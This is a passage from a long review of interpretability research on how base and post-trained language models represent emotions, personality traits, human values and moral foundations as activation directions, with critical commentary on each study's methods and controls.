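Gemma's early layers already have a rough version of the final arrangement, much of which is present in its initial word vectors. Between layers 22 and 26, the similarities and neighbors move close to their final form, and the valence correlation rises. Arousal settles slightly later, at layer 27. The results are almost the same at every layer from 27 to 34, so they do not depend on having chosen layer 31.

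The directions also become readable as words at about this depth. Hollowell used each direction to score all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, then checked where the emotion's name ranked. The median rank was about 23,700 at layer 22, 5,400 at layer 23 and 3,900 at layer 24. Common emotion words did not become readable much earlier than rare ones, so word frequency does not explain the improvement.

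Hollowell did not test whether directions for other concepts also become readable at layer 23. If they do, the jump at that layer reflects a general change in how Gemma prepares its output and has little to do with emotion. Without this control, we can't conclude that Gemma forms its emotion concepts there.

### The problem with Claude's stories

Hollowell kept Claude as the writer for both models so that a difference between Gemma and Claude could not come from who wrote the stories. If Gemma had written its own, Hollowell could not have told whether a difference came from the stories or from how each model represents them.

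This works well for comparing two models, but less well for finding out what a base model learned from human writing. Claude may write about grief or joy in a more stereotyped way than people do. It may also use similar gestures and phrases for similar emotions, and any model that registers the wording will then place those emotions together. Gemma still has to register it, so the result is some evidence about Gemma, but the stories themselves may supply part of the geometry. The nearly identical variance shares in Claude and Gemma are less impressive for the same reason. Xing and colleagues found that different models given the same material tend to produce very similar tables.

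Hollowell looked for the same geometry in text other than the stories. The study ran Gemma on 47,274 documents from public collections and selected the 723 that most strongly activated the emotion directions. For each of the 14,535 pairs of emotions, it measured how closely their activations rose and fell together across the tokens of those documents. These measurements correlated with the table of cosine similarities at .907.

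This support is weaker than it looks from the number, because two directions that point almost the same way will usually rise and fall together on any text, emotional or not. The check shows that the similarities carry over to how the directions respond to other documents, but not that Hollowell would have obtained the same directions from stories written by people.

The individual passages are also mixed evidence. Every direction was at least one standard deviation more active on its own stories than on ordinary text. But for 90 of the 171 emotions, the token with the highest activation in the whole collection was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". The directions respond to emotional passages in general,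 but the single token where a direction peaks could easily mislead a researcher.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, addressed the problem more directly by studying base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2. They obtained emotion directions from a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, then compared them with directions from eight human-written datasets, which included English tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was .83 to .88 in the base models and .89 to .94 in the post-trained versions.

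Results were more modest in a classification test. In the base models, classifiers using only the part of the activations that had captured emotion in the synthetic sentences averaged 40 to 47 percent accuracy at identifying emotions in the human-written texts. So emotion directions from synthetic text carry over to human writing, but imperfectly. The study is less informative about the circle. Reichman and colleagues interpreted the main axes from the order of the emotions along them, and Hollowell describes them as resembling valence and dominance rather than valence and arousal.

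The stories are probably a bigger problem for arousal than for valence, since van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of writer mattered much more for arousal in their two post-trained models. Hollowell's .67 comes from another set of stories, so nobody yet knows how much of it is due to Gemma and how much to Claude's way of writing about calm and agitation. Running the same procedure on base Gemma with stories written by people would help separate the two.

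### Other texts and methods

Several studies have trained classifiers to recognize emotions from activations. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It reports scores of at least .998 for telling eight emotions apart in every model, where 1 is perfect and .5 is chance. However, the texts contained strong emotional keywords, which made the task easy.

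*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) used a more varied set of about 400,000 utterances and found that information about emotion appears early and peaks before the final layer. According to Hollowell, it included both pretrained and fine-tuned models, and classifiers applied to the pretrained ones identified the correct emotion 69 to 76 percent of the time. Both studies show that base models distinguish emotions. But a classifier can separate eight emotions whether or not they are arranged by valence and arousal, so neither result is evidence for those axes.

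Sun and colleagues looked for the valence and arousal axes using Reddit comments that people had labeled with 27 emotions. Their models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, were all post-trained. In Llama, a single component correlated with valence at up to .89, but no single component correlated with arousal above .54. The number of emotions can explain the apparent disagreement with Hollowell, because base Gemma also usually lost its arousal component when Hollowell used only 27 emotions.

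Sun and colleagues then used regression to find the weighted combination of components that best predicted the valence and arousal scores each model gave to the 27 emotion words. In Llama, the correlation rose to .97 for valence and .87 for arousal. A similar fit in base Gemma reached .89 for arousal. They also projected Llama's activations for 44,728 English words onto the fitted axes, which is a better test because a regression on only 27 emotions can partly fit chance patterns. The correlation with human ratings of these words was .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. They point out that isolated words are a hard test for arousal, which depends more on the situation.

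They also plotted the 27 emotion directions on the fitted axes and found a rough circle. This is weak evidence for Russell's model, because the axes were fitted to the ratings, so if the ratings form a circle, the plot will tend to form one too. Sun and colleagues note that this is not strictly guaranteed, since the ratings concern emotion words while the directions come from Reddit comments. But the closer the fit, the more the plot must resemble the ratings.

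*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* reports a different shape. Choi and Weber's two main models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, have the names of base versions, although the paper does not call them base models. The texts were again Reddit comments with human labels, which avoids the problem of machine-written stories. The researchers prompted each model to choose the emotion from a list and analyzed only the comments it classified correctly, about 19 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Mistral. The geometry therefore comes from the easier cases for these models, and it may partly reflect the task of choosing a label.

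Choi and Weber trained classifiers on model activations to distinguish pairs of emotions, and used each classifier's accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. They made a two-dimensional map from these distances and compared it with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. They later found a significant match in 34 of the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model. The test evaluates both dimensions together, so a layer could be significant because valence matched well, even if arousal matched poorly.

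On these maps, neutral comments were at the point of a V, with positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Human ratings often have this shape because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant states both tend to be arousing. If a model reproduces this shape, valence and arousal are not independent in that model, and a single axis from misery to joy misses part of the structure.

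Choi and Weber tested for such a bend by comparing ordinary straight-line distances with distances measured in short steps between neighboring emotions. When they reduced the map to one dimension, the second method kept neighboring emotions together clearly better, because it could unroll the V into a line from negative through neutral to positive. With two or more dimensions, the methods performed almost equally well. They conclude that the space is nearly flat, with a modest bend. The bend is fainter in Hollowell's base Gemma 2 27B, where the extremity of an emotion's valence has a correlation of .24 with its position on the second component. A bend this slight is not a serious objection to representing emotions as directions.

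The number of dimensions is a bigger limit on the comparison with Russell's circle. Choi and Weber found that the differences among emotions were spread over many dimensions, though they attribute some of this to noise. In base Gemma 2 27B, the first two components together explain only 40 percent of the variance. The other 60 percent includes differences that valence and arousal don't capture, and we can't tell from a match with the circle whether those differences resemble human emotion.

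## Personality: comparing trait structure in models and people

Personality research is closely tied to text because the Big Five came out of the study of vocabulary. According to the lexical hypothesis, people need to talk about how they differ, for example in generosity or laziness, so languages acquire words for the differences that matter most. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed almost 18,000 English terms for describing people. Later psychologists cut the list to a few hundred adjectives, which they used to collect the ratings behind the Big Five.

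If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on text could learn the same structure in two ways. It could learn from descriptions of people, because if kind people are often generous, writers will often use both words for the same person. It could also learn that the meanings of "kind" and "generous" overlap, without learning anything about how people differ.

Human personality ratings may also reflect the meanings of trait words as well as people's actual traits. In the 1970s, Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that raters rely largely on their sense of which words belong together. A rater who has called someone kind may also call them generous, whether or not they are. To the extent that this is true, the Big Five describe relationships between words, and a language model should reproduce them easily.

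### The Big Five, and warmth and competence

A second line of research studies the impressions people form of one another. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues asked people which trait words go together and found two main axes, one from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Psychologists now usually call them warmth and competence. The Stereotype Content Model, which *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) summarizes, uses them to explain why people feel differently about different groups. People tend to pity groups they see as warm but incompetent and envy groups they see as competent but cold.

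Warmth and competence are compatible with the Big Five because they describe impressions at a coarser level. Warmth is close to agreeableness, and competence overlaps with parts of conscientiousness and openness. But a model can reproduce warmth and competence without reproducing the Big Five.

Models can also distinguish warmth from competence. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) trained probes to detect how warm and how competent a model takes a chatbot user to be. On real user messages, the two predictions had only a weak negative correlation. This is roughly what one would expect if the probes measured different things, since a casual message may seem friendly but unprofessional.

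### Trait words in 18 early models

Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, compared language models with a classic set of human ratings, in which people rated themselves or someone they knew on 435 adjectives. They mostly used models trained to fill in blanks in text rather than predict the next token. They put each adjective into a sentence about how "those close to me" describe the speaker's personality, with two blanks just before the adjective, and recorded the model's activations at the blanks. These activations depend on which other words the model predicts alongside an adjective like "kind" or "lazy".

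The main model was Microsoft's DeBERTa. For 75 percent of adjective pairs, its correlation had the same sign as the correlation in the human data. Most of the disagreements involved pairs that were almost uncorrelated in the human data. Only 4.5 percent of all pairs had a statistically significant human correlation and the opposite sign in DeBERTa.

Cutler and Condon compared the components using Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine similarity between two components' lists of adjective weights. By the convention they cite, values above .95 count as identical and values from .85 to .94 as fairly similar. The first three components scored .89, .79 and .79, so only the first meets the standard for fair similarity. The three resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Neuroticism and openness did not appear as separate components.

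The results varied modestly with the sentence and the list of adjectives, and greatly with the model. Large general-purpose models recovered the same three traits about equally well. Compressed models and one trained on medical records did poorly, and one built to detect toxic comments recovered only one dimension. None of the 18 models recovered neuroticism or openness. Cutler and Condon tried many models and sentences before choosing their main ones, so their best figures are probably somewhat too favorable.

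The main version of DeBERTa was also trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But large versions without this extra training did about as well, so pretraining seems to be enough for the three traits. The training text was also gathered before ChatGPT existed, so this is unusually good evidence that a model can learn part of the trait structure from human writing.

Cutler and Condon doubt that neuroticism and openness are among the most basic dimensions of personality, because both are absent in the models. They add that the fourth and fifth components are also weaker in the human ratings. But the models may have failed to capture these two traits.

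### Five components from 208 stories

A later study did report all five. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave models 208 short personal stories, each followed by a request for one adjective describing the author. They recorded the log-probability of each of 100 trait adjectives. When an adjective takes several tokens, this is the sum

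log P(adjective | story) = Σ_j log P(token j | story, earlier tokens)

Some adjectives are rare regardless of the story. The average was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious". The researchers therefore centered the data and extracted components using singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. The first five components explained 74.3 percent of the variance, and the sixth was much smaller than the fifth. They matched the five to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

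The 74.3 percent figure probably comes from a base model. Suh and colleagues tested both base and post-trained models and don't say which model produced the figure, but they name base Llama 3.1 70B as the source of two related analyses of the same probabilities. When they used the adjective probabilities to predict the personality behind each story, the base version was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the post-trained version in all four pairs of Llama models. One of these comparisons is doubtful because the published results for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct are identical to those for Mixtral 8x22B.

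The bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories from instructions that set each Big Five trait high or low, giving 32 combinations. The stories were therefore designed to differ in five ways, and any model that picks up these differences should produce adjective probabilities that vary in about five ways. If the instructions had used a theory with six traits, the result might well have been six components.

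The match with the Big Five was also loose. "Careless" had the largest weight on the component labeled extraversion, and "anxious" had the largest on the one labeled openness. The study shows that base models can connect a person's behavior with suitable trait words, but it is poor evidence that they organize personality into five factors on their own.

### Geng and colleagues' 385 traits

Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a much larger set of traits that no single theory had selected. Their human data came from a quiz that had gathered 77.4 million ratings from about 3.4 million anonymous volunteers. After filtering, 414 scales remained, with a median of 26 ratings per character on each scale. The final comparison used the 385 scales for which they could also get a usable direction from the model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct.

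To get the directions, they adapted persona vectors, an existing method for finding the direction of a single character trait. For each end of a scale, they told the model to play characters known for that trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". Five characters, ten everyday scenarios and three responses per character in each scenario gave 150 responses per end. A second model discarded responses that did not clearly express the trait. The direction is the usual difference of means between the two ends.

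The resulting table of similarities correlated with the human table at r = .77. For individual traits, the median correlation between a trait's row in the model's table and the same row in the human table was .80. The worst matches included "Coke" to "Pepsi" and "Greek" to "Roman", which hardly count as personality traits.

Two axes accounted for 59 percent of the variance among the directions. The larger accounted for 37 percent and separated "knowledgeable" from "ignorant", "diligent" from "lazy" and "precise" from "vague". The other accounted for 22 percent and separated "warm" from "cold" and "forgiving" from "vengeful". Geng and colleagues identify the two axes with competence and warmth, and note that they resemble Rosenberg's axes.

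Post-training may partly explain the size of the competence axis. *The Assistant Axis* ran a similar analysis on 240 traits in post-trained models and found a main component with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. It interprets this component as closeness to the model's usual assistant character. Geng and colleagues' first axis looks rather similar, so it could partly reflect how far each trait is from a careful, well-informed assistant.

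The character names also make the match look closer than it would otherwise be. Geng and colleagues chose the characters whom people had rated highest and lowest on each scale, so some information from the human table entered the prompts. If people rate the same characters as both brave and loyal, the same names will appear in the prompts for both traits, which will tend to make the two directions alike. Names must have been reused often, because the 385 scales used ten characters each, or 3,850 places, and there were only 877 different characters.

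Geng and colleagues therefore repeated the extraction with the trait words alone. On the 220 traits for which every version of the prompt worked, the correlation was .635 without character names and .775 with both names and trait words. The .635 is the safer estimate, but the 220 traits are probably less harmful on average than the full set. Without a character to play, the model often refused to act out harmful traits, and 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales yielded too few usable responses.

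Geng and colleagues also ran the model on lines spoken by 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts, and compared the activations with the 385 directions. The median correlation between the resulting personality profiles and human ratings was .33. The directions seem to reflect how a character talks more than what the character is like. For example, people rate Aladdin as a spontaneous goof-off, but the model's profile of him was studious and disciplined because he talks cleverly.

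### What the same test on a base model would add

Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is latent in language. This is plausible, but they studied a single post-trained model, so they can only infer that the structure comes from pretraining.

A base version of the same model exists, but it can't reliably follow an instruction to play a character. The base model could instead be run on responses the post-trained model has already written, which would test whether it represents the traits when it reads about them. It could also continue third-person stories about cunning or honest people, which would test whether it also uses the traits when it writes. A correlation near .6 in either test would be good evidence that the structure was there before post-training. If only the first test succeeded, post-training may mainly have taught the model to act on distinctions it could already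 represent.

*The Assistant Axis* ran a test similar to the first one on Gemma 2 27B. The base model processed the post-trained model's role-play of 275 roles, such as "jester" and "consultant", and the main components of the roles were nearly identical in the two models. This suggests that base models represent differences between characters, though two models given the same text tend to produce similar results anyway.

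Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, came closer to the second test, and their results were much less favorable to base models. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires covering 16 traits and feelings, such as extraversion, empathic concern and loneliness. For each trait or feeling, they gave the model questionnaire answers with the relevant items at the maximum or the minimum, followed by open-ended questions. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction for that trait or feeling. They then compared the 16 directions with the correlations among the students' scores.

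They also gave each model a real student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the other questionnaires as that student. They trained probes to predict the student's actual answers from the model's activations during this task.

| | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, post-trained | Qwen 2.5 14B, base | Qwen 2.5 14B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the directions and the students' correlations | −.06 | .37 | .13 | .66 |
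| Match between correlations in the probes' predictions and the students' | .82 | .83 | .82 | .84 |
| Strength of correlations in the model's own answers (students = 1) | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.53 |

The match for the directions was at most .14 in all seven base models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, the base version of Geng and colleagues' model. The post-trained version scored .42. On its own, this would suggest that post-training creates the structure.

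But the other two rows make that unlikely. The base models' own answers reflected relations between traits, and the probes recovered similar correlations from base and post-trained models. The probes are weaker evidence than the .82 suggests, because they were trained on the students' answers and may have picked up some of the human structure there. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, their predictions for individual students correlated with the true scores at only .29 on average. Still, when Hsu and colleagues shuffled that model's activations among students, the correlations in the predictions became much weaker, so the activations must contain some of the information.

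A base model may not carry a personality over from a list of questionnaire answers to an unrelated open question, since nothing in pretraining requires it to treat the list as a description of whoever speaks next. That would explain why the directions failed in Hsu and colleagues' study, while the base version of Gemma did well with text in which the characters were already speaking. Running Geng and colleagues' test on base Qwen with both kinds of text would check this explanation.

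The last row of the table also shows that traits correlate more strongly in the larger models than among the students. Cutler and Condon saw the same in DeBERTa, where the average size of the correlations was .25, compared with .09 in the human ratings. They attribute the gap to noise in the ratings. Noise can't fully explain Hsu and colleagues' result, because the correlations in models of 7B and larger were still exaggerated after they corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires.

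### Why clustering trait words failed

Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, reached a more negative conclusion about the lexical hypothesis. They turned 2,818 trait adjectives into vectors with an embedding model, which is a language model trained further to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They then sorted the vectors into six groups with k-means. The most cohesive group contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable". These words share a negative prefix and a negative tone, but they don't describe one trait.

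The use of clustering explains much of the difference from the earlier results. A personality factor has two ends, so "kind" and "unkind" belong to the same factor with opposite signs. A component can represent this, but a clustering method puts each word into one group and cannot mark two groups as opposites. Five factors have ten ends, so six groups could not have separated them all. Bouguettaya and Stuart report that other clustering methods made little difference, but any method that assigns each word to a single group has this limitation. Many adjectives also belong partly to two factors, and clustering can place each in only one group.

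They also embedded each adjective in isolation, so the embedding of a word like "cold" combined its meanings for weather and for people. When Cutler and Condon put "cold" in a sentence about personality, its nearest neighbors were "aloof", "detached" and "unfriendly".

Missing context is not the whole explanation, because Bouguettaya and Stuart also analyzed adjectives as they appeared in a million Reddit comments. These fell mostly into two groups: general descriptions, such as "effective" and "patient", and negative feelings, such as "upset" and "angry". But in these comments, "effective" may describe a medicine and "upset" a passing mood, so the groups may reflect what people discuss on Reddit more than they reflect personality.

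Clustering the 300 items of a Big Five questionnaire recovered four of the five traits, but not extraversion. Full sentences about behavior gave a much better result than single words. However, the embedding model had been fine-tuned on personality text, so this result provides little evidence about what models learn from pretraining. A component analysis of the same word vectors would show how much of the poorer result for single words came from the clustering.

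### Human values from questionnaire items

Whether a correlation is positive or negative matters even more for human values. In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle in which neighbors are compatible and opposites conflict. For example, a person who cares a lot about power tends to care less about the welfare of all people. A method that can't produce negative correlations will therefore miss the main feature of the theory.

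Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tried to recover the circle from the wording of a questionnaire alone. The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of 19 values, and each item describes what is important to a person. Because the items are similar in form, even items for conflicting values have similar raw embeddings. The researchers therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each item's embedding, as emotion studies subtract the average over all emotions.

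This step always produces some negative similarities. If n vectors add up to zero and have the same length L, the average dot product between pairs is −L²/(n − 1). The relevant evidence is therefore which values end up opposed, and on this the embeddings agreed well with human data. Across the 171 pairs of values, similarities from the best embedding model correlated at .74 with human data pooled from 49 countries, accounting for 55 percent of the variance. On a two-dimensional map, the values formed a rough circle, with power far from concern for others.

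Pellert and colleagues also applied the method to three personality questionnaires and found that it widened the range of correlations between items. They did not compare these correlations with people's answers, so the wider range does not show that the correlations became more accurate.

The value result shows that the items' meaning is enough to recover much of the circle, without data on who agrees with them. It doesn't establish what a base model learns from pretraining, because all five models had further training to produce embeddings. The questionnaire is also freely available online, so the training data may have included it together with explanations of the theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since they never told the models what the study was looking for. But an item's embedding could reflect training text about that item even if nobody asks the model about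 it.

### Knowing how traits go together and having a personality

All of these studies measure relations among traits. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct can write as a cunning schemer or as a kind friend, and the directions come from contrasts between such roles. The same relations are useful for writing any character, so we can't infer from them which character, if any, is the model's own.

This knowledge can even be mistaken for a personality. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested whether models could identify which Big Five trait a questionnaire item measures, and the largest models were almost always right. Such a model could answer extraversion items consistently because it can identify the trait they measure, whether or not it behaves like an extravert elsewhere.

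A stable position among the traits would be better evidence of a personality. *The Assistant Axis* looked for one by comparing each post-trained model's usual activations with its trait directions. Gemma was closest to traits such as "calm" and "methodical", Qwen to "pensive" and "meticulous", and Llama to "strategic" and "patient". But conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move the models away from these positions.

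It makes even less sense to assign a base model a single position in activation space, because the model produces different characters depending on how the text begins. Even for an assistant, a position counts as a personality only if it corresponds to consistent behavior, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' answers to personality questionnaires often don't predict their behavior.

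## Morality: testing for the moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory makes two predictions that researchers can test in a language model. The foundations should be separable, and they should fall into two groups, individualizing and binding. According to the summary of the theory in *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand*, the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) concern how people are treated, and the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) concern what people owe to their communities.

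*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) also proposes that people inherit a "first draft" of morality, which culture then revises. Experiments on language models can't test this claim, because a model that learns the five concerns from text shows only that people's writing contains them, whatever their origin.

### Several foundations or one kind of harm

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) argues that moral judgment depends on perceived harm, meaning an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. In one of its examples, people who read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried, judge that he did something wrong, although "gish" is not a word. Norm violations and negative feelings also matter, but they are not enough. An adult who spits in their own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts onlookers, but the act does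 not seem immoral.

On this account, the victim can be a person, a soul or a social order, so people can moralize very different things. Conservatives, for instance, judge disloyal acts such as burning the flag more severely than liberals do, and they also see more harm in them.

Studies of people have not settled the dispute. Schein and Gray point out that scores on the theory's standard questionnaire correlate at .88 for loyalty and authority, .80 for sanctity and authority, and .72 for care and fairness, which is hard to reconcile with five distinct mechanisms. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) used samples totaling 11,496 people and found that five factors fit the answers poorly. Its model splits the three binding foundations into five, keeps the two broad groups, and adds a general factor that may reflect a tendency to agree with any item.

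Both Moral Foundations Theory and Schein and Gray's harm-based theory allow for separate foundations in a language model, so finding them would not show which theory is right. Schein and Gray accept that the foundations differ from one another, as genres of music do, and deny only that each has its own psychological mechanism. A model that distinguishes disloyalty from impurity may therefore be distinguishing two kinds of perceived harm, although Yu and colleagues treat this separability as support for Moral Foundations Theory.

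### Testing directions on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues studied seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each in a base and a post-trained version. They started with a published set of one-sentence vignettes about moral violations, such as a person mocking a stranger. GPT-5 mini then wrote more until each foundation had over 200. A sixth category described breaches of social convention. Experts reviewed the new vignettes, and 39 participants rated a sample of them almost as morally wrong as the originals (3.31 versus 3.45 on a five-point scale).

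For each foundation, the researchers took the average activation at the last token of its vignettes and subtracted the average for the breaches of convention. Subtracting this baseline should remove whatever the vignettes share only because they describe someone breaking a rule.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled with a single foundation. A post's score is the dot product of its activation with the direction. To measure how far the scores of posts about a foundation (A) differ from those of a comparison group (B), which the paper variously calls social-norm and non-moral posts, they used

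W̃ = W(A, B) / σ

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. σ is the typical spread within a group. If the two distributions have the same shape, a W̃ of .5 means that one is shifted by half a standard deviation from the other.

All 35 combinations of the seven base models and five foundations showed some separation, with W̃ from .16 to .71. Authority had the highest median (.39) and loyalty the lowest (.24). These differences are modest. Chance is 50 percent, and in the median base model a randomly chosen authority post outscored a randomly chosen comparison post 61 percent of the time, while a loyalty post did so 56 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as "highly separable", which is too strong for these posts.

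The choice of layer also makes the results look stronger. Each W̃ comes from the best layer among those where the foundation's posts scored higher than the comparison posts, as expected. In base Llama 3.1 8B, the foundation's posts scored lower at 33 percent of layers on average. The study didn't test random directions, so it is unclear how much separation this selection would produce by itself. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger values, but it might explain some of the smaller ones.

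Even a clear separation from the comparison posts would not show that the foundations are distinct. All five directions have the same baseline of posts without moral content, so each would separate its own posts from that baseline even if it mainly represented wrongdoing in general. To show that a model distinguishes loyalty from authority, for example, a researcher has to compare those two directly.

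### Changes after post-training

Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts a structure formed during pretraining. The adjustments differed by model family. W̃ for care rose by .35 in Llama 3.1 8B, and W̃ for sanctity rose by .25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, separation fell for all five foundations, by .09 to .34. Llama 3.1 70B changed by at most .14 on any foundation.

The researchers measured each change at the base model's best layer. This puts the post-trained model at a disadvantage, because the base model's score at that layer is partly due to chance. The increases are therefore more convincing than the decreases. However, the post-trained Qwen2.5 models also tended to have lower or similar values when the researchers used each model's own best layer.

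The directions also became more consistent across layers in the Llama models. The share of layers where posts scored the wrong way around fell from 33 to 4 percent in the 8B model and from 25 to 3 percent in the 70B model. So pretraining supplies some moral structure, but post-training can contribute a lot. The increase of .35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B is nearly as large as the median separation for authority, the foundation that base models separated best.

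### Features behind the directions

To see what the directions consist of, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for four models, two of them base models. At every fourth layer, they selected the ten features most closely aligned with each foundation's direction. They then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most. GPT-5.1 described what each feature's passages had in common, and five people familiar with the theory checked the descriptions.

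Some features fit their moral foundation well. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, separate care features responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. Base Llama had care features for early childhood and for children's vulnerability, and a sanctity feature for Christian children's education.

Other features look more like topics than moral concerns. One of the authority features is for mentions of assistants and their job titles, and one of the care features is for low-calorie food. The method found no loyalty feature with high confidence in any of the four models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the small sample of documents. They may be right, but loyalty was also the foundation that base models separated least well on Reddit.

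### Steering the answers to moral questionnaires

Yu and colleagues ran steering experiments to test whether the models use these directions. They added each direction to the activations at the end of a questionnaire item, at seven strengths from −20 to +20 percent of the typical activation length. They computed the model's rating as Σ t · p(t), where p(t) is the probability of answering t on the five-point scale.

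In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, ratings on the matching foundation rose and fell almost linearly with the push. But the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest upward slope that met their standard, so the result means that almost every combination has at least one suitable layer. The average slope implies that the strongest push raised the rating by only about .08 points in base Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about .28 in the post-trained version. Post-training increased the figure from about .03 to .52 in Mistral but made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive.

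Steering with the ten sparse features had a larger effect than steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also lowered the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test by up to 3.45 percentage points, compared with 0.60 for the whole direction.

These experiments have no random-direction control and report only the rating for the matching foundation, so a push that made a model agree more with every item could pass the same test.

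In another experiment, which addresses part of this problem, the researchers steered the models along a direction running from authority to care and gave them a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. They corrected the scores for any general tendency to give high ratings. Steering toward care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader scores that include them, 76 percent of the changes had the predicted sign. All six changes had the predicted sign in five of the seven base models, but none did in base Mistral and only one did in base Qwen3. Answers to a single question about political views moved in the predicted direction in only 4 of the 14 models.

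The value results are the best evidence in the study that some base models use a moral distinction they learned in pretraining. They cover only the contrast between care and authority, so they don't show that the models use all five foundations separately.

### Six probes in base OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions with one another in three base models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo-2 1B and 7B are ordinary models, while OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 small subnetworks at every layer. For each of six foundations, including liberty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences. Each pair contained a moral sentence and a neutral one with similar length, syntax and topic.

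All six probes reached 100 percent accuracy at their best layer, though each test had only 16 sentences. They also did well at the first layer, so individual words may be enough for this task. A comparison with static embeddings could test this.

In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity between the six directions was about .26 over the layers where the directions were stable. If the model had only a general detector of moral content, the similarity would be close to 1. If the foundations had nothing in common, it would be close to 0. One way to picture the result is to write each direction as

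v_i = √c · g + √(1 − c) · u_i

where g is a component that all six share, the u_i are unrelated to g and to each other, and every vector has length 1. The cosine between any two directions is then c. With c = .26, the shared component accounts for about a quarter of each direction's squared length. The rest includes whatever is specific to the foundation, but also noise and accidental features of the sentences.

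For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was .013, which rules out the possibility that the method makes any six directions look alike. But tense and topic have no reason to resemble each other, so the comparison shows only that six moral concerns have more in common than six unrelated properties of a sentence. A harder test would use six related non-moral concepts, such as kinds of illness or accident.

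Comparing each foundation with its own neutral sentences was important because subtracting the same neutral average from every concept makes the resulting directions similar, even if the concepts are not. When the study used one shared set of neutral sentences for six non-moral concepts, the average similarity between their directions rose to .53.

The study also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions", the number of principal components needed to explain 90 percent of their variance. Five is the maximum possible for six directions after subtracting their average, and six random directions also reach it. The result rules out a single moral detector but doesn't show how the foundations are related.

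### Early in pretraining

The Allen Institute released 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, so Reblitz-Richardson could track the directions as they formed.

| Training step | Average similarity of the directions | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | .18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | .31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | .34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | .29 | 96–98% |

The model starts with random parameters, and the probes perform at chance. Within 5,000 steps, the moral sentences become easy to recognize and the directions come to share a component. The directions then slowly become less similar, which may mean that the model is learning to tell the foundations apart better. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the geometry settles before accuracy does, but similarity and accuracy rise together for most of this period, and the evidence for a gap comes mainly from the checkpoints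 between steps 2,000 and 5,000.

These checkpoints are good evidence that the structure comes from pretraining, because they precede any instruction data that a developer might add late in training. Such measurements can be fragile, however. In an earlier run without a fixed random seed for the probes, the similarity jumped at every 5,000th step, and the jumps disappeared when the seed was fixed.

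### Dilemmas between two foundations

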